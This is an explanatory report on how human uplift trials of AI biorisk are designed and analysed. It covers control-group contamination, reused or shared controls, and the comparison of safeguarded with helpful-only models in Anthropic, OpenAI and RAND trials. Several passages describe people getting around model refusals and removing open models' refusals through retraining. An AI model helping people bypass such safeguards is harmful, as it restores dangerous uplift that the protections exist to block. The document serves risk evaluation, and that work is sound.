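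Control participants can come across AI summaries in search results and AI-written web pages without trying to cheat. Active Site blocked the summaries, but a firewall can't reliably filter out AI-written pages. These pages probably matter less than a chatbot would, because participants can't ask a page about their own failed experiment.

Summaries and AI-written pages are contamination in a comparison with the tools of 2021, but a comparison with today's internet should include them.

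Participants also talk to each other. If someone in the LLM group mentions over lunch which method worked, the control group gets an AI's advice second-hand. Paskov and colleagues call this a spillover, and use "contamination" only for direct use of AI by the control group. Spillovers are more likely when participants already know each other, as people from the same company or university course often do. They are harder to detect than contamination, since the person who benefits may not know that the advice came from an AI.

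### How common cheating is

Active Site asked its control participants afterwards whether they had used AI during the study. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any of the conclusions.

This check could hardly have changed the main result. Even if those four people had been among the control group's five successes, removing them would have left 1 success in 72 against 4 in 77, still not a significant difference. The check is more informative for cell culture, where the P value was 0.059 and removing four successes from the control group would have lowered it to about 0.03.

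People may not admit to breaking rules, so four is a minimum. The seven who didn't answer had withdrawn or lost contact with the study. They probably counted as failures, in which case any AI use by them didn't raise the control group's success rate.

Control-group AI use was higher in an online experiment in Argentina. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve on a computer, with or without an AI assistant, and paid them according to how well they did. About 13% of the control group probably used AI anyway. There was direct evidence for 6%, and the other 7% were counted because the length of their answer jumped abruptly. The 13% is approximate because pasting in one's own draft can also cause a jump.

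The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one comes from asking people and the other from inspecting their work. But people may well cheat more when they are alone at a computer with money at stake than when they are in a laboratory with a filtered laptop.

### What contamination does to the numbers

Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, and that a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit. The control group's success rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The measured gap falls from 20 percentage points to 16, and the risk ratio falls from 3 to 2.1.

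In general, if p₀ is the true success rate without AI, p₁ the rate with it, and c the share of the control group that gets the full benefit of AI:

**Measured gap = (1 − c) × (p₁ − p₀)**

**Measured risk ratio = p₁ / [p₀ + c(p₁ − p₀)]**

The last column of this table uses the earlier sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| Share of controls with the full benefit of AI | Control group's success | Measured gap, in points | Measured risk ratio | People needed per group |
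|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20 | 3.0 | about 59 |
| 5% | 11% | 19 | 2.7 | about 67 |
| 13% | 12.6% | 17.4 | 2.4 | about 83 |
| 20% | 14% | 16 | 2.1 | about 101 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 1.5 | about 290 |

If a fifth of the control group cheats, the researchers need about 70% more people. They could easily miss an effect as large as a tripling if they don't allow for this when planning the experiment.

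Contamination distorts ratios most when success without AI is rare, as it usually is in misuse research. If the true rates are 1% and 21%, the same one-fifth contamination still shrinks the gap by only a fifth, from 20 points to 16, but it cuts the risk ratio from 21 to 4.2 because the control group's success rate rises from 1% to 5%.

Light use biases the result less. If 5% of the control group uses AI for a quarter of the time and gets a quarter of the benefit, the 20-point gap shrinks to 19.75 points. The admitted cheating in the Active Site trial was roughly on this scale, so contamination is unlikely to explain the trial's main result unless many more people cheated without admitting it.

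### Keeping AI out, and what it costs

Blocking AI on the devices and the network is the strongest measure, and it is most effective when participants can work only on site. Active Site banned home study to keep all the work on site, but the ban also made the trial less realistic, because a person determined to learn a technique would read about it in the evening, with or without AI.

Blocking too much makes the control group weaker than a real person with a browser. Someone at home can post a question on a forum or email an expert, but Active Site's participants couldn't. Even though both groups had the same limits, these can hurt the control group more, because an LLM can partly replace the stranger who would have answered the question. Suppose posting on forums would raise the control group's success from 10% to 13% but the LLM group's only from 30% to 31%. Banning posts would then make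 the uplift look like 20 points, when it would be 18 with an ordinary internet connection. This error is in the opposite direction to the one from contamination, but the two won't generally cancel out.

If participants could post on forums, anyone could answer their questions, including a person pasting in a chatbot's reply, and a single generous expert could guide one participant through a task. Read-only access gives a cleaner comparison but makes the control group slightly artificial.

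Trusting participants to follow the rules is much easier. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the two affected tests. For the other, they asked participants not to look at the answers and were confident that they complied. Trust may be adequate when participants have little to gain by cheating, but a sceptical reader cannot check whether they followed the rules.

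Separating the groups limits talk between them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest staggering schedules or recruiting people from scattered places. In a laboratory, though, giving each group its own room and equipment can bias the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that one participant can contaminate shared equipment with microbes and spoil other people's samples. If the groups have separate equipment, all the damage from one careless person falls on one group and can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

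Monitoring software can record which programs and websites participants use. Active Site had such logs, but software on a study laptop can't record what participants do on their own phones at home. Researchers can uncover some of this hidden use with an amnesty, in which they promise no penalty for admitting AI use and then ask participants about it at the end of the study.

Pay is harder to get right. McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for reaching milestones because real attackers may be highly motivated, but these bonuses also give control participants a reason to use a chatbot. Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees would rather use incentives that encourage people to follow the rules than rely on catching those who break them. A designer could, for instance, pay part of the bonus for keeping to the assigned condition, though this works only if someone can verify that participants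 did so.

Even when blocking works perfectly, participants know which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists two threats from this. Control participants may become demoralised and give up, which inflates the measured uplift, or they may try harder to prove that they don't need AI, which shrinks it. In the Active Site trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so neither reaction seems to have been strong.

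### Analysing people who broke the rules

Removing control participants who used AI can bias the comparison with the treatment group. People who cheat probably differ from people who don't, and the treatment group still includes people who would have cheated, because researchers can't identify them.

In the earlier example, suppose the fifth who cheat are the most determined participants. Without AI, they would succeed 20% of the time and everyone else 7.5%, which averages 10%. AI raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points.

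| Analysis | Treatment group | Control group | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody had cheated | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Everyone counted as assigned | 30% | 14% | 16 |
| Cheats removed from the control group | 30% | 7.5% | 22.5 |

If some control participants break the rules and use AI, counting everyone in their assigned group makes the measured effect too small. Removing the cheaters also biases the result. If the strongest participants cheated, removing them makes the control group look too weak and the effect too large, while removing the weakest makes the effect too small. Researchers rarely know which kind of participant cheated, so they can't tell whether removing them makes the estimate too high or too low.

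A better correction keeps everyone in their assigned group and divides the gap between the groups by the difference in their rates of AI use. Here, all of the treatment group and 20% of the control group used AI, so the estimate is 16 / (1 − 0.2) = 20 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect, because it is the average effect on people who would follow whichever assignment they got.

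The method has its own assumptions. The assignment must affect results only through the use of AI, so a control group that gives up out of disappointment would violate this assumption. There must also be no participants who would use AI only if told not to. Researchers need to know how many people cheated, because underestimating that number leaves the corrected effect too small. The result also doesn't apply to people who would use AI regardless of the rules. These people may matter most in misuse research, since someone planning an attack won't be put off by rules either.

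The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend comparing the groups as assigned for the main analysis and using the complier average effect as a check. This is sensible because the main analysis then doesn't require guessing who cheated. But contamination makes uplift look smaller, which favors a developer who wants to show that a model is safe. A finding of no uplift therefore needs good evidence that the control group did not use AI. This evidence matters less when the study finds large uplift, because cheating would usually mean that the true effect was even larger.

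Hong and colleagues' separate analysis of the 128 participants with good attendance doesn't correct for contamination, because a control participant who came to every session and used ChatGPT at home would still be included.

### When people refuse to work without AI

All of these methods work only if people agree to join a control group. METR's experiments with software developers show how people can become unwilling to do so within a year.

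In METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR started a second experiment in August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, who submitted more than 800 tasks. When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

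METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take AI two hours and a person twenty.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, an average of 24%. If the developer withholds those two from the experiment, it measures a saving of only 10%, however carefully METR randomises the rest.

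Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The timings became less reliable too, because people who work with AI agents often do something else while the agent runs. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the recruitment problems, but it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

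METR is considering several other designs. More people might accept a period without AI if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Assigning each developer to one condition for all their work would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but it would make people even less willing to join and require more participants for the same precision. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop people from choosing what to submit. METR also plans to use surveys, data on how developers already work, and tests of AI agents working alone, none of which needs an AI-free group.

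Researchers usually set the tasks in biology experiments, so participants can't hold back the ones that suit AI, but people can still decline to take part. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so every volunteer had to accept that they might do eight weeks of laboratory work without AI. This was feasible with students in 2025, but as more students come to rely on AI, those who still accept may be increasingly unusual.

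## Comparing several models with one control group

If people who will work without AI are becoming harder to find, developers have good reason to compare more models with each control group. New models also come out faster than trials can be run. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, with other releases in between. For each model, a developer can recruit a new control group, share one control group among several models, or reuse one from an earlier trial.

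### What each arrangement saves and risks

Suppose a developer wants to test four models with ten people in every group. Giving each model its own control group needs 80 people, while sharing one control group needs 50. Sharing only works if all four models are ready at once, so that each person can be randomly assigned to one of the five groups. It therefore suits models that come out together, or a new model and its predecessor.

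Every comparison in a shared design depends on the same control group, so it makes sense to put more people there. If results vary equally in all groups and k models share the control, the estimates are most precise when the control is √k times the size of each treatment group. With 50 people and four models, that means about 17 controls and 8 people per model, which lowers the standard errors by only about 5% compared with five groups of ten.

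The bigger problem is that every comparison shares the control group's chance error. If the group happens to contain unusually weak participants, all four models look more helpful than they are, so four impressive results are weaker evidence than four from separate trials. The ranking of the models isn't affected, because subtracting the same control score from each leaves the differences between them unchanged. So a developer who only wants to know whether a new model beats an old one doesn't need a control group.

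Reusing an old control saves the most time, since the developer only has to recruit a treatment group. But chance no longer decides who is in which group, and anything that has changed since the earlier trial becomes part of the result:

**Measured uplift = true uplift + (what a control group would score today − what the earlier one scored)**

Suppose 10% of a control group succeeded last year, but 14% would succeed today because the web now has better explanations. If 24% of people succeed with the new model, its uplift over today's internet is 10 points, but comparing it with last year's control group gives 14. Testing thousands more people with the model wouldn't remove this 4-point error.

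Recruiting more capable people the second time, or people with more practice at using AI, also inflates the result, because the whole improvement is attributed to the model. Harsher marking or a shorter deadline makes the model's effect look smaller than it is.

Developers can fix some of this by keeping the old submissions and asking graders to mark them again, shuffled among the new ones, which removes differences in marking. They can also run a small new control group to check the old one, although a group of half a dozen people will reveal only a large change.

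Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* offers its laboratory trial results as a mid-2025 baseline for later studies. A later study using this baseline would need similar students, the same eight-week duration and the same internet restrictions. The baseline would still be imprecise, because only five control participants completed the core tasks.

### The 2025 planning trials

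Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. That two-day planning trial compared Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with one shared control group, according to the models' May 2025 system card. Each group had 8 to 10 contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

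The internet-only control group averaged 25% (± 13), people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (± 11), and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). Anthropic reports the uplift as a ratio, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The differences from the control group are 17 and 38 percentage points.

Anthropic's threat analysis treated ratios up to 2.8 as acceptable and ratios of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the lower line, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule out the need for stronger protections. The caution was reasonable. If the control had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9, and two groups of this size could easily differ by 3 points through luck alone. A weaker control would have raised Sonnet 4's ratio as well, but Opus 4 would still have led by 21 points. (Even that lead may be too large, because the trial used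 an early and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.)

No model could have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5, in this trial, because a perfect score of 100% is only four times the control group's 25%. Anthropic had an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that meant the gap between the groups, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible gap was 0.75. A developer who sets a threshold as a ratio needs to know roughly how well the control group will do.

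The same system card gives a ratio of 1.53 for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in a previous round. Deloitte had since updated its marking scheme, and the 1.53 is based on the updated version. This makes the marking comparable across the two rounds, but it doesn't make the participants comparable.

Epoch AI found the companies' biorisk evaluations to be weak evidence and objected that it is impossible to know exactly what they measure. But it accepted that they show the risk, broadly understood, is plausible.

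Anthropic claims little more than that for its planning trials. It calls them imperfect proxies that leave out hands-on know-how, access to materials and persistence, but says they show that AI could plausibly help a non-expert attacker. It also helped fund a larger laboratory study. Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results private because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. This keeps dangerous details secret, but it also makes the objection hard to answer in public.

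### Three virology trials and their controls

A second series of trials shows how reusing a control group could have changed a conclusion. In its virology protocol trial, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a detailed laboratory protocol, with or without Claude. By November 2025 it had results for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and it calculated each model's ratio from the control group in that model's own trial. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the later control group scored higher.

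Dividing each model's score by its reported ratio gives the control's score. The last column shows the ratio each model would have had if Anthropic had used the Opus 4 trial's control for all three.

| Model | Score with the model | Control's score | Reported ratio | Ratio with the Opus 4 trial's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
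| Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 2.44 |

Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of increasing capability. Opus 4.5's ratio was slightly below 2 against its own control group and would have been well above 2 against the earlier one. Using its own control group was the right choice because the earlier group had only half as many days. But the ratio was so close to 2 that if one of the 11 people in the control group had scored 0.1 lower, it would have been 2.02.

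Separate controls don't make the trials fully comparable either. Extra days might help people with Claude and people without it by different amounts, so the ratios for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 still measure uplift under different conditions.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised the Opus 4.5 group's score from 0.668 to 0.61, and its critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining the change. If the control's score stayed the same, Opus 4.5's ratio falls to 1.80, about the same as Opus 4's. If Anthropic also revised the control's score, the ratio might have barely changed.

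Anthropic also changed its threshold that month. The protocol can have up to 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin it. Under the old rule, either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would have been a warning sign. The new threshold is an average of fewer than 1.8, which Anthropic considers a better match for the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. The new rule counts only the failures of people with the model, so the control group no longer affects whether a model meets the threshold.

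### The virology trial for Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported the next round in April 2026. The participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in bioweapons or biodefence, and each had 16 hours.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | about 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
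| Mythos Preview agents alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |

Anthropic gives the control's result only in a chart. The figure of 11.6 was read off that chart in an online summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*. It is approximate, since the same summary gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's text gives 6.6. Another online summary, *Section 2*, reads the control's average score as 0.27, compared with 0.68 for the agents.

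Mythos Preview's 4.3 failures would have met the old warning threshold of 4.5 but were far from the new one of 1.8. Anthropic had published the stricter threshold two months before announcing this result. Still, someone who reads only the April card wouldn't learn that the model had passed the old threshold.

The control group has only six people, but the gap here is more than seven failures. If control participants typically varied by about 3 failures around their average, a group of six would estimate that average to within roughly 3 either way. That is precise enough to show that Mythos Preview helped, but not to detect whether control participants had improved by one or two failures since the previous trial, which a developer would need to know before reusing an older control. Anthropic reports a significant improvement only over the control, and describes Mythos Preview as better than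 Opus 4.6 "on average".

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also weak because that group's data very probably come from an earlier trial. Its result of 6.6 is identical to the figure Anthropic published in February. The April card doesn't say when the control participants took part. If they also come from the earlier trial, the Mythos Preview group has no control from its own time, and its participants may differ from everyone they are compared with. If the control group is new, the problem affects only Opus 4.6.

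The Opus 4.5 group came from an earlier trial with its own control group of 11. Its participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while those using the two newer models had three. People appeared to do worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the different conditions may explain some of the differences. With ten people in each group, chance may explain the rest.

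### Agents working alone

In the five agent-only runs, Mythos Preview wrote the protocol with no person involved. An agent here is a model running in software that lets it use tools and keep working on its own. Anthropic added these runs to test whether a better software setup and more tools would close gaps it had seen when people used the model.

If agents do much better than people using the same model, the people are probably limiting its performance, perhaps by asking poor questions or ignoring good advice. Uplift could then grow considerably as users learn or hand over more of the work to the model. If agents do worse, people are contributing something, such as catching mistakes.

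In this trial the two had similar results, at 4.0 and 4.3 failures. The agents' protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that people wrote with Mythos Preview. A typical PhD biologist therefore seems to have added little to what the model could do alone, although the best person made only two critical failures and no agent made fewer than three. Five runs are too few to tell whether a difference of 0.3 is real. The agents also had extra tools, and people given the same tools might have done better than the agents.

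The agent-only result suggests what a person might get by delegating the whole task, if they could set up the agents and recognise a usable answer. It doesn't measure uplift, because no participant was involved.

Agents could also help a developer who wants to reuse an old control. Unlike people, they don't get better at using AI from one year to the next, and the developer can run the old model again under the new trial's conditions. If its score changes, the web, the tools or the marking have probably changed, so the old control's score is suspect too. Even if its score stays the same, the old control may be out of date because people have changed.

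### Uplift judged without a control

The April 2026 system card also describes a "catastrophic biology scenario uplift trial" that had no control group. Anthropic gave all ten participants, again PhD-level biologists, access to Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan. Several outside experts then graded each plan. The result would have been notable if at least one plan had been both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met the first two conditions, and the graders thought the results were in line with those of earlier models.

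If nobody succeeds with the model, that supports the limited conclusion that it didn't make many people successful, even without a control group. Uplift in the success rate can't be larger than the success rate with the model, because the rate without it can't be below zero. With only ten participants, though, this limit is loose, since a true success rate as high as 26% would still produce ten failures about one time in twenty.

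A positive result would have been much harder to interpret, because a strong plan might have reflected the biologist's skill rather than the model's help. To say that the model had substantially uplifted a plan, graders had to imagine what the same biologist would have written without it. They also couldn't judge blind, because they knew that everyone had the model.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported a creative biology trial with a control group. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs worked for up to 20 hours over three days, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Those with Claude scored about twice as high, though graders didn't broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Without the control group, the trial would have shown only that the plans were weak, much as in the scenario trial, and not that Claude had raised the scores.

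Expert red-teaming also relies on imagined comparisons. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is like consulting a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might partly be an illusion, because people find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field.

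### Small controls and estimated controls in 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 doesn't include the virology protocol trial, but it does include a new chemical trial, in which seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control but gives no scores. Groups this small can produce a statistically significant result, because if the model made no difference, the three control participants would take the bottom three places in only 1 in 120 trials. But one unusually good or bad chemist would be a third of the control group, so the size of the uplift would be very uncertain even if Anthropic had published it.

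The scenario trial was run again with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of LLMs. Anthropic describes no control group. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all of their plans had critical gaps. The gaps are better evidence about the level of danger than the reported uplift, because the teams had nothing to compare their experience with.

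Anthropic got its strongest evidence from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six PhD-level biologists each worked with an LLM expert for 16 hours, and all six teams had Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

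Compared with two eight-hour days, 72.5 days implies a 36-fold speed-up, but the 72.5 days is the graders' guess, because nobody did the work without AI. The graders may well be right that it would have taken weeks, but they might also have been estimating the time for a slower and more thorough job than the one they were marking.

The comparison between specialists and generalists uses real results, but it compares kinds of people, not access to AI. Anthropic says the outcome suggests that Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". That assumes the specialists would have won without the model, which is likely but untested. If all six teams were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five, so the result fits Anthropic's explanation, but it would also be unsurprising if the specialists had kept a modest advantage and been unlucky.

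Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to its threshold for help with novel weapons but didn't cross it, and still restricted access to the model's frontier biology capabilities. Adding six teams without AI, three of generalists and three of specialists, would have directly tested whether the model closed the gap between the two groups. Some of those teams might have needed more than three months to match the graders' estimate.

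## Choosing the model version: safeguards on or removed

In the virology protocol trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave participants a helpful-only version of the model, which its customers can't use. The average of 4.3 critical failures therefore measures how PhD-level biologists performed with a model that has no safeguards. They might have made more errors with the safeguarded version, because it would probably have refused some of their requests.

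### What each version can show

Researchers can give a treatment group at least four versions of the same model. The safeguarded model is the right choice for measuring how much uplift a product gives today. The result then includes the effects of refusals, partial answers, and any success participants have in getting around the safeguards.

Researchers can also turn off the safety classifiers but leave the refusal training in place, as Hong and colleagues did. An experiment with this version estimates how much uplift the product would provide if its filters failed but the model still refused some requests.

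A helpful-only model shows what people could do if every safeguard failed. It is also a rough guide to the risk from stolen weights, since a thief could run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing.

The most pessimistic choice is a model whose developers have removed its refusals and trained it further in the dangerous field, as an attacker with skill and money might. This choice matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights.

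| Version | What an experiment with it estimates |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded model | What the product adds today |
| Classifiers off, refusal training intact | What it would add if only the filters failed |
| Helpful-only model | What it would add if all safeguards failed |
| Model retrained to its worst case | What skilled people could get from leaked or published weights |

For an open model, the helpful-only test reflects real conditions. Many open models already have "uncensored" versions that anyone can download, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with thousands of people who couldn't have done it themselves.

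An open model's refusal rate applies only to the version tested. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across kinds of harm and turns of conversation. That figure is useful to a business running Beam unmodified, but it doesn't show what someone could do after retraining the model.

### How safeguards change the measured uplift

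Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 30% succeed with the internet and a helpful-only model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. If the treatment group gets the safeguarded model instead, suppose a quarter of its members get full help despite the safeguards and the rest do only as well as they would with the internet alone. The group's success rate is then 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%, so the uplift is 5 percentage points.

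This assumes that refusals don't take up people's time. But people may spend hours rewording requests before they go back to the web, which leaves them less time for the task. If the lost time cuts success among the other three quarters from 10% to 2%, the AI group's success rate is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2% = 9%, slightly lower than the control group's.

In general, let p₀ be the success rate with the internet, p₁ the rate with a helpful-only model, s the share of people who get full help despite the safeguards, and d the number of points that everyone else loses through wasted time. Then:

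**Uplift with safeguards = s × (p₁ − p₀) − (1 − s) × d**

When a quarter of people get full help, the uplift turns negative once the loss exceeds 6.7 points, and when only a tenth do, a loss of 2.3 points is enough. Such a negative result is not evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, because anyone who gets past the safeguards is still three times as likely to succeed.

Researchers can separate the model's capability from the protection its safeguards give by randomly assigning people to three groups: the internet only, the safeguarded model and the helpful-only model. Here are the three comparisons for the original example, in which people lose no time to refusals. The last column again gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

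| Comparison | Success rates | Difference, in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: helpful-only model against the internet | 30% and 10% | 20 | about 59 |
| Protection: helpful-only model against safeguarded model | 30% and 15% | 15 | about 118 |
| Remaining uplift: safeguarded model against the internet | 15% and 10% | 5 | about 680 |

The uplift that remains with safeguards on is by far the hardest of these to detect. With 50 people per group, a trial that tested only the safeguarded model would have about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference, even though the same model triples people's chances of success once its safeguards are removed.

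The 15 points of protection are also less stable than the 20 points of capability. Paid participants may give up after a few refusals, while a determined attacker might keep trying for weeks. If someone published a reliable way around the safeguards, the share of people getting full help could rise from a quarter to nearly all, and the uplift would return to about 20 points without any change to the model.

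A refusal rate is a poor substitute for a group that uses the safeguarded model. Mahato (2026) points out in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* that refusal rates don't show how much useful information remains in the answers people do receive. They also don't separate the model's own refusals from the effect of safeguards that others have added. Mahato tested six configurations of biology assistants. Two met a standard set in advance, but both did so because of how the same Claude Opus model behaved, not because of the added safeguards.

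### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

Two trials published in January 2024 show why the model version matters and how hard it is to isolate its effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) studied 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

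In the treatment group, the 25 experts had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered risky biological questions directly, while the 25 students had the standard version with its refusals. OpenAI limited the research-only model to the experts for security reasons, and they worked at a secure site where staff supervised them and took away their phones.

Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Most finished in about three hours. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

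| Cohort | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness | Conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research-only | 0.88 | 0.82 | about 1% |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 | 0.41 | about 10% |

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive, so the correction sets a stricter standard for each one. OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at that measure and made no correction. This is only a weak hint of uplift, because it depends on singling out one measure after seeing the results.

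OpenAI also questions whether the usual standard of statistical significance suits this kind of research. Significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, but for a developer checking for danger, missing a real effect may be worse. This is a fair reason not to be reassured by the result. OpenAI itself said that research-only GPT-4 "may increase" experts' ability to get information about biological threats, but it was unsure whether gains of this size would matter in practice.

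OpenAI gave the experts the research-only version and the students standard GPT-4, so the trial can't show how much the model version or the kind of participant contributed to the students' smaller gain. Refusals may have contributed, since OpenAI saw students spend a good deal of time trying to work around the standard model's safeguards. But the students also knew less biology, so they may have asked less useful questions or missed more errors. The groups also differed in their experience with LLMs, which about half of the students and very few of the experts used every day. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have needed to give some experts standard GPT-4 or some students the research-only version.

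The refusal counts are also rough. The percentages in the table come from a search for typical refusal wording. When OpenAI had GPT-4 look for problems, it flagged 28 responses in the student group and 17 in the expert group, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. Both methods also picked up some technical errors, which may account for many of the experts' cases.

### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial, which used two LLMs available in summer 2023, called LLM A and LLM B, with their safeguards on. Twelve teams of three people played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had LLM A, and one also had LLM B. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

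Eight experts scored the plans' biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). The overall score is the geometric mean of the two scores, so a plan that is strong on one but unworkable on the other still scores badly.

| Access | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| LLM A and internet | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
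| LLM B and internet | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either LLM and internet | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but with only 12 teams, the trial could have missed a real effect. The teams' individual scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the overall effect, so LLMs could have made the plans noticeably worse or better.

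Refusals clearly limited the help people got from LLM A. Mouton and colleagues found from the chat records that it refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to the internet. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". If people with an LLM do most of their research on the web, their plans will resemble those of people who had only the web.

LLM B discussed an attack more readily, but the teams using it did worse on average. They spent time checking its claims and gathering useful information that it gave in small pieces. The result could be an example of the negative uplift described above, but with four teams per group, a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

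The results of three other teams suggest that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had an LLM. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their scores of 2.12 and 1.25 were among the three lowest in the exercise. The third was made up of people skilled at getting LLMs to answer despite safeguards, and it got the highest score, 5.24.

This last result is weak evidence that the safeguards had been hiding a dangerous capability. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, and say that the team didn't rely on the LLM for its central tactics either. The team's score is also somewhat inflated, because the experts didn't discuss its plan as a group, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

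### Why the model version doesn't explain the difference

The two trials' results differ less than their conclusions. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect, and the interval in the RAND trial, by Mouton and colleagues, includes a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues still concluded that LLMs at the time could not assist with planning a biological attack, while OpenAI thought GPT-4 might help experts a little.

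OpenAI names its research-only model as one possible reason for the different conclusions, along with its larger sample, different marking scheme, use of individuals instead of teams, and much shorter working time. The tasks also differed. Answering a set question about one stage is easier than writing a coherent plan for a whole attack, and an LLM may help more with the first. With this many differences between two inconclusive trials, we can't tell how much the refusals mattered.

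A better test of the safeguards would randomly assign similar people to either the safeguarded or the helpful-only version of the same model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial of Claude 3 that seems to have done this, using both versions and 30 experts in three groups. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trial found no significant uplift, but with an average of ten experts per group, it could have detected only a very large difference between the versions.

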